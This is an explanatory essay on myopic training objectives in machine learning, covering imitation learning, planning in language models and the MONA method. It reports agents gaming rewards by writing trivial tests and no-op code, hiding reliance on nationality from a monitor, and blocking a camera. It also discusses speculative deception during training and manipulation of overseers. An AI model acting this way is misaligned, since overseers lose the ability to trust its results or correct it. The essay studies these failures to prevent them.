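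Ignoring the future does no harm here, for the same reason it did no harm in the bakery example. During training, the next context is always the real text, so a wrong prediction does not change what the model reads next.

The result does not hold for a model that always writes the most likely next token. Suppose 60% of texts start with A, half of them continuing with C and half with D, while the other 40% are all "B E". The greedy model starts with A and produces a text with a probability of 30%, although "B E" has a probability of 40%.

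A perfect predictor also copies any foresight in the behaviour it learns to predict. If it learns from the games of chess grandmasters, it will play moves that prepare an attack ten moves later, although the loss never measures who wins, and it will copy their blunders just as accurately.

### When a model reads its own output

When a model writes its own text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early error can affect everything after it. The same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning.

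Suppose a car's policy takes the wrong action 1% of the time in the states that an expert driver visits. If mistakes did no lasting harm, the policy would average one mistake in 100 steps. But Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound. The first mistake may put the car on the grass, where the expert never drove, so the policy has learned nothing about what to do there. If every later action is wrong, the policy averages 37 mistakes in 100 steps.

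For an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the extra loss is at most Tε in the first case and T²ε in the second, if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first bound is 1 and the second is 100. The second bound is uninformative, because no policy could lose more than 100. The quadratic growth is easier to see at ε = 0.0001, where doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps quadruples the average number of mistakes made by the car that never recovers, from about 0.5 to 2.

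*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a linear bound of uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. However, ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. The car above is wrong in 37% of those states, so with u = 1 this bound is also 37 mistakes.

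To lower that error rate, the learner needs data from its own mistakes. Their method, DAgger, runs for several rounds. In each round, the learner drives, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. Training then covers the states where the policy needs to improve, as it did for the left/right learner.

### Why the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic

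The quadratic bound treats the error rate per step as fixed, but a learner can lower that rate by training on longer demonstrations. A policy that errs at random 1% of the time has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-step demonstration, and less than a 1% chance of reproducing five such demonstrations. The logarithmic loss therefore clearly distinguishes it from a policy that never errs, and longer demonstrations make smaller error rates detectable.

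Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the same parameters apply at every step, and some setting of them reproduces the expert exactly. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected shortfall is then at most proportional to

R · log(number of candidate policies) / n,

where R is the highest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. The quadratic growth returns if each step has its own separate parameters, because what the learner discovers about one step then says nothing about the others.

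Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained experts by reinforcement learning and then trained imitators only to predict the experts' next actions. For a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between imitators and experts did not grow with the length of the task, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. In simplified experiments with text, performance also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

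For language models, a similar theorem covers any score between 0 and 1 for a finished text, such as whether a proof is correct. It assumes that one of the candidate models exactly matches the source of the training texts. With a million candidates and 10,000 training texts, there is 99% confidence that the best-fitting model's average score is at most about 0.06 below the source's, however long the texts are.

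*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no candidate model exactly matches the distribution of the training texts, as when a small model learns from the output of a much larger one. The error can then grow with the length of the text. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions over texts are identical. If the best candidate is at a distance of 0.0001 from the training distribution, next-token prediction may pick one at a distance on the order of 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens.

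Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this growth in general. The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for extracting that information is impractical. For a simplified class of language models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Single-step training therefore risks compounding errors, but mainly when the learner can't represent what it is copying or has too little data.

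### How later losses shape earlier computation

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each token. When it predicts later tokens, it can read the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss on a later token therefore depends partly on what the network computed earlier. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, the full gradient is

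Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

Ordinary training uses both the terms with j = i, which improve the current prediction, and the terms with j > i, which change the computation at position i so that it helps with later predictions.

This gives the network an incentive to prepare for later tokens but not to influence them, because those tokens are already fixed in the training text. The network can't lower its loss by steering the text towards an easier subject. In the first section's terms, next-token prediction is compatible with consequence-blindness but doesn't produce cognitive myopia.

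Preparation could also happen by accident. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish "pre-caching", where the network computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where the computations most useful now also happen to help later. To tell them apart, they trained networks without the terms for j > i, so that each network could still read earlier hidden states but training never adjusted those states to help later predictions. The resulting increase in loss, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching matters.

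They first built a task that is hard without pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers. At each position, it usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A small network can do this if it computes the function for each number as it arrives and stores the result, but it struggles to compute all ten values when the sum is needed.

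At p = 0.1, ordinary training reached a scaled loss of 0.016 and myopic training reached 0.97, not far below the 1.26 for always answering zero. At p = 0.01, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. The network with ordinary training still learned to store results at p = 0.01, even though a stored result then has about a 90% chance of never being needed. Wu and colleagues also found the stored values in the hidden states of the networks with ordinary training.

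On ordinary English, the gap was much smaller. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 gained from that text. The myopic network did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but did worse later in the passage.

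Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size. They started from ordinary pre-trained versions, so part of the gap may come from the change of training method. The trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in today's larger models, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

### Planned rhymes

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case of preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, internal features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

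The intervention matters because a hidden state can carry information about a later word without affecting the words in between. Changing the planned word changed the line that led up to it. A good predictor of human poetry would learn to plan this way, since poets often choose a rhyme first and the choice affects the rest of the line. But Haiku was trained further after the next-token prediction stage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the planning came from that stage.

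How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's hidden computation contains about the tokens it will write. The computation mainly reflected the next few tokens for strings that follow an artificial grammar, where nearby symbols matter most, but it also contained relatively much information about distant tokens for paths through a graph. This held whether the networks were trained to predict one token at a time or several.

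### A simple path that next-token training does not find

The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists, but training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a puzzle that is easy to solve backwards. Several paths lead out from a central node, like the arms of a star. The model reads a shuffled list of all the links, along with the start, which is the central node, and the goal, which is the end of one arm. It must then write the nodes from start to goal in order.

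Only the first step requires foresight, because every later node has just one outward link. The model could find that step by starting at the goal and following the links back to the centre. Yet GPT-2 models and Mamba, which has a different architecture, picked the right arm no more often than chance, about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. They had fitted all 200,000 training examples perfectly, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs.

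Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way training gives the model the correct earlier nodes as it predicts each new one. To predict the third node, the model only has to look up where the second node's link leads. It quickly learns this shortcut, which they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The later nodes then contribute almost no loss, so they provide no further help in learning to trace the path backwards. With two arms, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has a total loss of log 2, or about 0.69, all from the first node.

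That one token gives little guidance. If tracing the path backwards takes five steps, and the network could learn each in ten ways, there are 100,000 combinations. If a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong, only one combination does better than guessing, and getting four steps right is no better than getting none right. The greedy collector had the same difficulty with the two halves of the banknote.

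Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave a trained model a wrong first node, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whatever the goal was. Even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they were trained to write the path in reverse, from goal to start.

They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the revealed part of the answer with uninformative placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole path from the question alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, and notes that the original failure occurs with as few as two arms of length five. Later work got ordinary next-token training to succeed on modified versions of the task, partly by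 presenting the graphs differently, so the failure depends on more than the objective.

The puzzle also doesn't let the model write out any intermediate steps before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result is consistent with proofs that next-token prediction can learn long chains of reasoning if the training text includes the intermediate steps. A model that first writes out the path from the goal, as current reasoning models could, doesn't need to do all the work before its first token. The experiment shows that a myopic loss can hide the part of a task that requires planning, but it doesn't show that language models can't plan.

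### Learners that change their own future inputs

A learner predicting the next token in a fixed set of texts can't affect what it sees next, but a recommender can, because the articles it shows may change what people like or drive some of them away. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether a learner with a myopic objective might come to exploit this. For example, a news service that drives away its least predictable readers will predict clicks more accurately without serving its remaining readers any better.

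They designed two simple tests, which they call unit tests. One resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the agent plays against its own previous action, which it does not observe. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. As with the button that brings +1 now and −10 later, an agent passes the test by taking the immediate reward. An agent that cooperates fails despite its higher return, because it is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs, which the designer set γ = 0 to prevent.

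In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 therefore raises the current squared error by at least 0.25 and lowers the error at the next step.

Simple learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though each kept its myopic objective. More frequent replacement also made failure more likely.

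The cooperation test shows how this can happen. In a group of cooperators, a learner that starts to defect earns 0.5 once, and the outer loop may copy it. From then on, the defector earns −0.5 per step while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators. No learner's own update credits it for the later benefit of cooperating, but the outer loop compares learners after that benefit has arrived.

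One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. Evidence for this comes from a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over an interval and produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced some cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also responds to a correlation between cooperation and reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too and so tends to get a better reward.

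The same effect appeared in Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The Q-learner estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it. Since it mostly repeats its previous action, most of its defections come after other defections and earn −0.5, which lowers the estimate for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. However, this required a first state of "cooperate" and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

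### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners among several copies of the environment so that each faces a different copy at the next step. A learner that cooperates then improves a competitor's next reward instead of its own, so cooperating gives it no advantage in the outer loop. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the simple learners. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

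The remedy did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with this outer loop changed their audience more than equally accurate ones without it. A single type of reader usually dominated within a few hundred steps.

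Context swapping made little difference to these changes, perhaps because the copies of the service diverge and need different recommendations. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change the audience, and it tests whether an outer loop can strengthen that effect when the recommender's own objective is short-sighted. Because the effect was built in, the simulation doesn't show how large it is in real services.

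Developers can act as an outer loop themselves. A company that tries several versions of a recommender each month and keeps the one with the highest revenue is selecting for effects that build up over a month, even if each version trains only on clicks. With so few versions to choose from, this selection is much weaker than selection from a population of hundreds.

### Other routes to far-sighted behaviour

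The imitators of the walking robot also show that a learner can copy far-sighted behaviour by predicting one step at a time. The negotiation experiments with IterPO show that optimising one reply at a time can produce foresight when the reward includes an estimate of what follows. Richard Ngo makes this point as part of his case against relying on myopic training.

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia*, which proposed the button test, describes several routes that are more speculative and depend on how a capable agent would reason. In the first, the agent reasons that its earlier and later versions think as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it expects 0. An agent that cares only about the current episode might therefore refrain, even though pressing would earn it one more point whatever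 its predecessor did.

In the second, the agent doesn't know which step it is on. Suppose pressing gives the agent +1 now but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that step expects to lose by pressing. Xu and Hubinger suggest that a system unsure whether it is still in training might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

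A third route involves an agent that reasons about why it exists. It can take 1 point and end the task, or give up 1 point so that the previous episode's agent gets 10. It may give up the point if it suspects that the earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.

These are thought experiments, not observations of trained systems. Myopic training would also discourage the behaviour in the first example, since an agent that refrains gets a lower reward in every episode than it would by pressing, though this pressure would stop once training ended.

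A prediction can also affect the event it is about. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores how a system trained only to predict accurately might come to make self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it leads customers to withdraw their money. A developer who publishes forecasts and then rewards their accuracy creates an incentive to make such forecasts, even with a horizon of one step. The incentive disappears if training uses only past events that the forecasts could not have affected.

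We also can't infer an agent's goal from the fact that it is myopic. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and that any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-term goal. They think an agent is unlikely in practice to have the related goal of doing well in training, because that goal seems more complicated than most training objectives.

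Hubinger has also argued that training could turn a short-term goal into a long-term one. Suppose a sales assistant is rewarded for every pair of shoes it sells today, but has come to care only about selling blue ones today. It passes up other sales, so it gets a lower reward. If it cared about selling blue shoes over many years, it would have a reason to sell every colour during training so that developers don't correct its goal. That would raise its reward today, so a myopic objective could favour the longer-term goal. But training could also raise the reward by making the assistant care about selling every colour, so the argument depends on that change being harder to make.

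## Can a short optimisation horizon prevent harmful multi-step strategies?

A short-sighted objective stops training from rewarding harmful plans whose gains come only later, though it doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the Google DeepMind method behind the Camera Dropbox example, uses this idea. Training optimises each step by itself, and foresight comes from an overseer who judges where the step is likely to lead.

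Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only if somebody notices. Other safety research tries to help people judge more of what an agent does. MONA, the method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, instead removes the agent's incentive to use strategies that human experts don't understand, and this doesn't depend on the overseer recognising bad behaviour.

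### Foresight from the overseer

In each state, a MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training applies a discount factor of 0 to the sum. Mathematically, approval is a far-sighted reward like the estimates of Q∗ discussed earlier, but it is based on different evidence. The overseer can spend days studying an action, ask the agent to explain it or commission a forecast, but is not allowed to look at what happened after the agent took it. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly.

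In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, most of it comes from the optimisation, which credits early actions with later rewards whether or not anyone understands the connection. With MONA, it comes from the reward, so an action gets credit for its future benefits only if the overseer can foresee them. The agent can still devise a plan that nobody else would have thought of, as long as it can convince the overseer that each step makes sense.

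A theorem about control incentives makes this more precise. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's reward. We can find these incentives by drawing an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The agent's action affects the state of the world, which affects the next state, and so on. The agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state, including whether the camera can see. In MONA only the current step's reward and approval count, and no chain through a later state leads to either.

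The theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad plan sound good. This is single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is easier to handle than multi-step reward hacking. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten, it can't use early steps to sabotage the evaluation of later ones, and it can't first move into a situation that no human has seen. The designer can also make the steps small enough to limit the damage. Farquhar and colleagues call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on having steps that somebody can evaluate accurately.

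The theorem also concerns only what the objective rewards, and a trained agent might have other goals (see the previous section). Farquhar and colleagues accept that such an agent could use a single action to commit its later selves to a long plan, even though training gave it no reason to.

### Experiments with coding and loans

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks of two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the first step credit for the reward at the second.

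In the coding task, the agent read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how well the tests should cover the problem. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured the programs' true quality with separate tests that weren't used in training. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve.

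Ordinary training led to a higher measured reward but worse results on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained this way was given a list-sorting problem. It wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed all ten tests, and leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. The MONA agent sorted the list. Agents tried trivial tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

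In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests. A trivial test is still correct, so it should earn as much at the first step as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, despite its instructions, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The experiment shows that MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests, but either the scoring model's bias or the agent's earlier training must have made thorough tests more likely.

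The agents also found a single-step hack: writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA would not have prevented this, but the length penalty discouraged it because such programs are long.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or alluded to it. But the designers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and spending predicted it only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

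Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above this limit while the monitor penalised almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced these agents' reward, so nationality was affecting their decisions. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still produced agents that used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

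They also checked whether the agents' two steps worked together. They gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack relied on little coordination between the steps. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

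In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to let each other win at low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The published tasks are therefore ones where the hack is easy to learn and easy to see. They show that MONA can remove the hack, but not how often ordinary training would produce it elsewhere.

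### Varying the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues used the Camera Dropbox environment to test longer horizons. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. The researchers took the approval reward from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

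With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance and no hacking. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. The one-step agent hacked more often with very noisy approval than with none.

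When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. A designer could in principle use the longest horizon that is still too short for the hack, but nobody knows in advance how many steps an undiscovered hack takes. Even a short horizon does not guarantee safety, since the first step of a hack may earn a high reward by itself.

To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack, one experiment began with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit, so the change in incentives had an effect of its own.

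However, this assumes an overseer whose judgements come from a policy that does what the designer wants. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tries replacing that overseer with a learned one. It starts with the data released from the original experiments, in which ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, and MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures don't come from a new training run, so they don't independently replicate the original result.

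Heath then trained two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval reward was the difference between these probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted 1,536 steps, about 31 full-length episodes, compared with around a million steps in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations had only one run, and longer training might have led to competent behaviour or to hacking. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody has identified the hack yet.

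### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the ban on looking at outcomes was necessary by repeating the loan task without it. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The trained agent still got no credit for its own later steps, but it learned the hack again, writing summaries that led the copy to use nationality. The arrows again formed a chain from the action, through a later event, to a reward used in training.

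Approval can depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser degree. Farquhar and colleagues rank the possibilities roughly from safest to least safe:

- The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself after this action.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
- A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
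- The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the action by the result.
- The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
- The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each step, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main experiments with language models used the second method. The failed version of the loan task resembles the fourth method, except that the untrained copy takes the place of the overseer.

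The third method has a less obvious weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, conclude that the decision will score well and bid up the price. They have no reason to tell the overseer why, so she would give high approval to a hack she doesn't understand.

Researchers often discuss these choices as process feedback, based on how an agent works, versus outcome feedback, based on what it achieves. The term "process feedback" doesn't specify whether the agent optimises each step's reward separately or the sum of the rewards, so it can sound safer than it is. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" once meant something like MONA to some researchers, but now typically means rewarding each step and still optimising the sum. Ordinary training in the coding and loan tasks did this, and the agents learned to hack their rewards.

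| Where a step's reward comes from | The step gets only its own reward | The step also gets credit for later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement made without seeing the results | MONA, which prevented the multi-step hacks | Process supervision as people usually practise it, which led to hacking in the coding and loan tasks |
| The results that followed | The modified loan task, where hacking returned | Ordinary training on outcomes |

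Hindsight feedback takes the opposite approach to MONA. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators a simulation of the consequences of an AI system's response before asking them to rate it, and reported that this improved alignment. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a cheap television has every feature he wants. He is pleased and gives a high rating, but he would have given a low one if he had first seen a simulation of himself unpacking the television and finding a feature missing.

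The two methods protect against different failures. Hindsight helps with flattery and false reassurance, which are rewarded within a single step and which MONA does not address. But it also rewards any longer strategy that ends in a good-looking result, including one that works by blocking the camera. A simulator offers some protection, because an agent gains nothing from a trick that works only in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold outcomes and address flattery by other means, such as having AI systems help human evaluators. Their loan experiment supports the concern about hindsight. However, they did not compare the two methods on the same task, so it is unclear which failure would do more harm in practice.

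The overseer can see some results of the agent's actions. In the discussion of their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action by an agent that operates a computer. If the agent clicks on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, the overseer sees the wrong page and can approve of going back.

### Does useful approval inherit the faults of reward?

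The main objection to this approach predates MONA. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on approval makes the overseer's job much harder without a clear gain in safety. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply, reward the agent if the reply is favourable, and let the algorithm assign credit to the earlier actions. With approval, she has to judge the email before anyone answers it. Similarly, an overseer can easily check who won a game of Go, but judging every move of a program that plays better than any human is extremely hard.

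Ngo also pointed out that any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action, an agent that looks all the way ahead will make the same choices when its reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available at the next step. Suppose honest work has an approval of 1 and ends the task, while preparing to tamper has an approval of 0 and leads to a step where the agent can collect 3. If a far-sighted agent simply adds up these numbers with γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 2.7 and wins. The converted reward charges the agent for that 2.7 in advance, so tampering is worth −2.7 + 2.7 = 0 and honest work wins.

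A short horizon therefore isn't the only way to get the behaviour that MONA aims for. But to convert the approval, the designer has to know it for every possible next action. Rohin Shah, later the MONA paper's senior author, replied that there is little point in converting it, because the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the agent would have to work it out again.

Ngo's most important argument concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda that would win over the overseer. To judge the first paragraph, she has to imagine where the book is going. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may work on her and lead her to approve the paragraph. If she can't imagine that much detail, she also can't properly credit the early steps of other complicated projects, such as building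 a rocket, where she has to know which bolts will be needed months later. Ngo therefore expected that approval good enough to train a competitive agent would have the same faults as a reward based on outcomes.

Shah accepted that approval is a handicap if people can specify the reward correctly, and that training on approval doesn't necessarily make an agent think short-sightedly. He defended approval on the grounds that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. In his example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race, which a person judging each action would not have approved of.

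A long horizon can magnify the harm from errors in a reward. Suppose the reward in one situation is too high by 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can stay there forever values the error at 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so it will give up nearly 10 in correctly specified reward to get there. An agent with γ = 0 takes the extra 0.1 if it is already there but gives up nothing to get there. Its mistakes can still add up over a long task, by the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ), so Shah's claim is better read as being about the kind of mistake than the total loss. Ngo granted a similar point about tampering that raises the reward at certain steps. But the myopic agent's advantage disappears if the overseer expects the extra reward and includes it in her approval for the steps that lead there.

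Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people can often judge an action without estimating its consequences, because much everyday judgement relies on habits and rules. He also hoped to give the overseer enough AI assistance to stay more capable than the agent. Ngo thought that for new and difficult tasks the overseer would have to predict outcomes, and that observing them would then be better than predicting them.

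The experiments support part of each position. The modified loan task confirms Ngo's warning that an overseer who scores steps by their results reinforces every step of a manipulative plan. The original tasks support Shah's position, because imperfect approval was enough to train useful agents that didn't hack. However, these tasks were unlike the rocket example, because they had only two steps and an overseer could recognise a good test or a neutral summary without predicting much.

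Lindner accepts that a manipulative plan could be the best policy under MONA, but told Filan that training is unlikely to find it because each preparatory step would have to look good to the overseer on its own. Filan replied that the danger depends on how much the overseer foresees. Suppose an agent sets up a complicated company that will make large profits by fraud. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees both the profits and the fraud will disapprove. But an overseer who foresees the profits and not the fraud might approve. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

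### The cost in capability

In theory, MONA with perfect approval loses no performance, and approval based on an expert's value function can produce an agent better than the expert, which imitation can't. Lindner expects a real advantage here because judging ideas is often easier than having them. He told Filan that he regularly sees students' research proposals that he recognises as excellent but would not have come up with.

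MONA's drawback is that it also discourages good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this a weak example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested that some opening moves that Go programs discovered would be better examples, since their value becomes clear only about ten moves later.

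Filan also proposed measuring how much performance this approach loses by training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. The reward in Go is correct, so any shortfall would be a real loss of performance. The published experiments can't measure this loss because the researchers chose tasks in which the measured reward was wrong. MONA agents earned less of that reward in the coding and loan tasks, but they did better by the designers' own standards.

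A designer can reduce the loss in performance by making each step longer, which gives the agent more room to find good strategies. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. He noted that standard RLHF is "kind of MONA already", because it optimises one response at a time. Step length matters more for agents that work alone for long periods. A developer might let a research agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the final result. But frequent expert judgements are expensive, and Lindner thought they would probably cost more than the simpler optimisation saves.

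### Do current systems need it?

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They advised developers to monitor agents more closely first, because people could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. In the discussion of their blog post, they added that there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind.

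Both judgements were about the systems of 2025. Farquhar and colleagues expected the recommended monitoring to stop being enough as agents became more capable. Developers would miss some reward hacks and be unable to correct others, for instance if an agent had spread too widely to replace or resisted being changed.

The published experiments can't show whether newer systems have reached that point, because they used an older model on tasks designed to make hacking easy to see. Finding out would require tests on realistic agents. Lindner told Filan he expected such tests to be much easier to run than when the project began.

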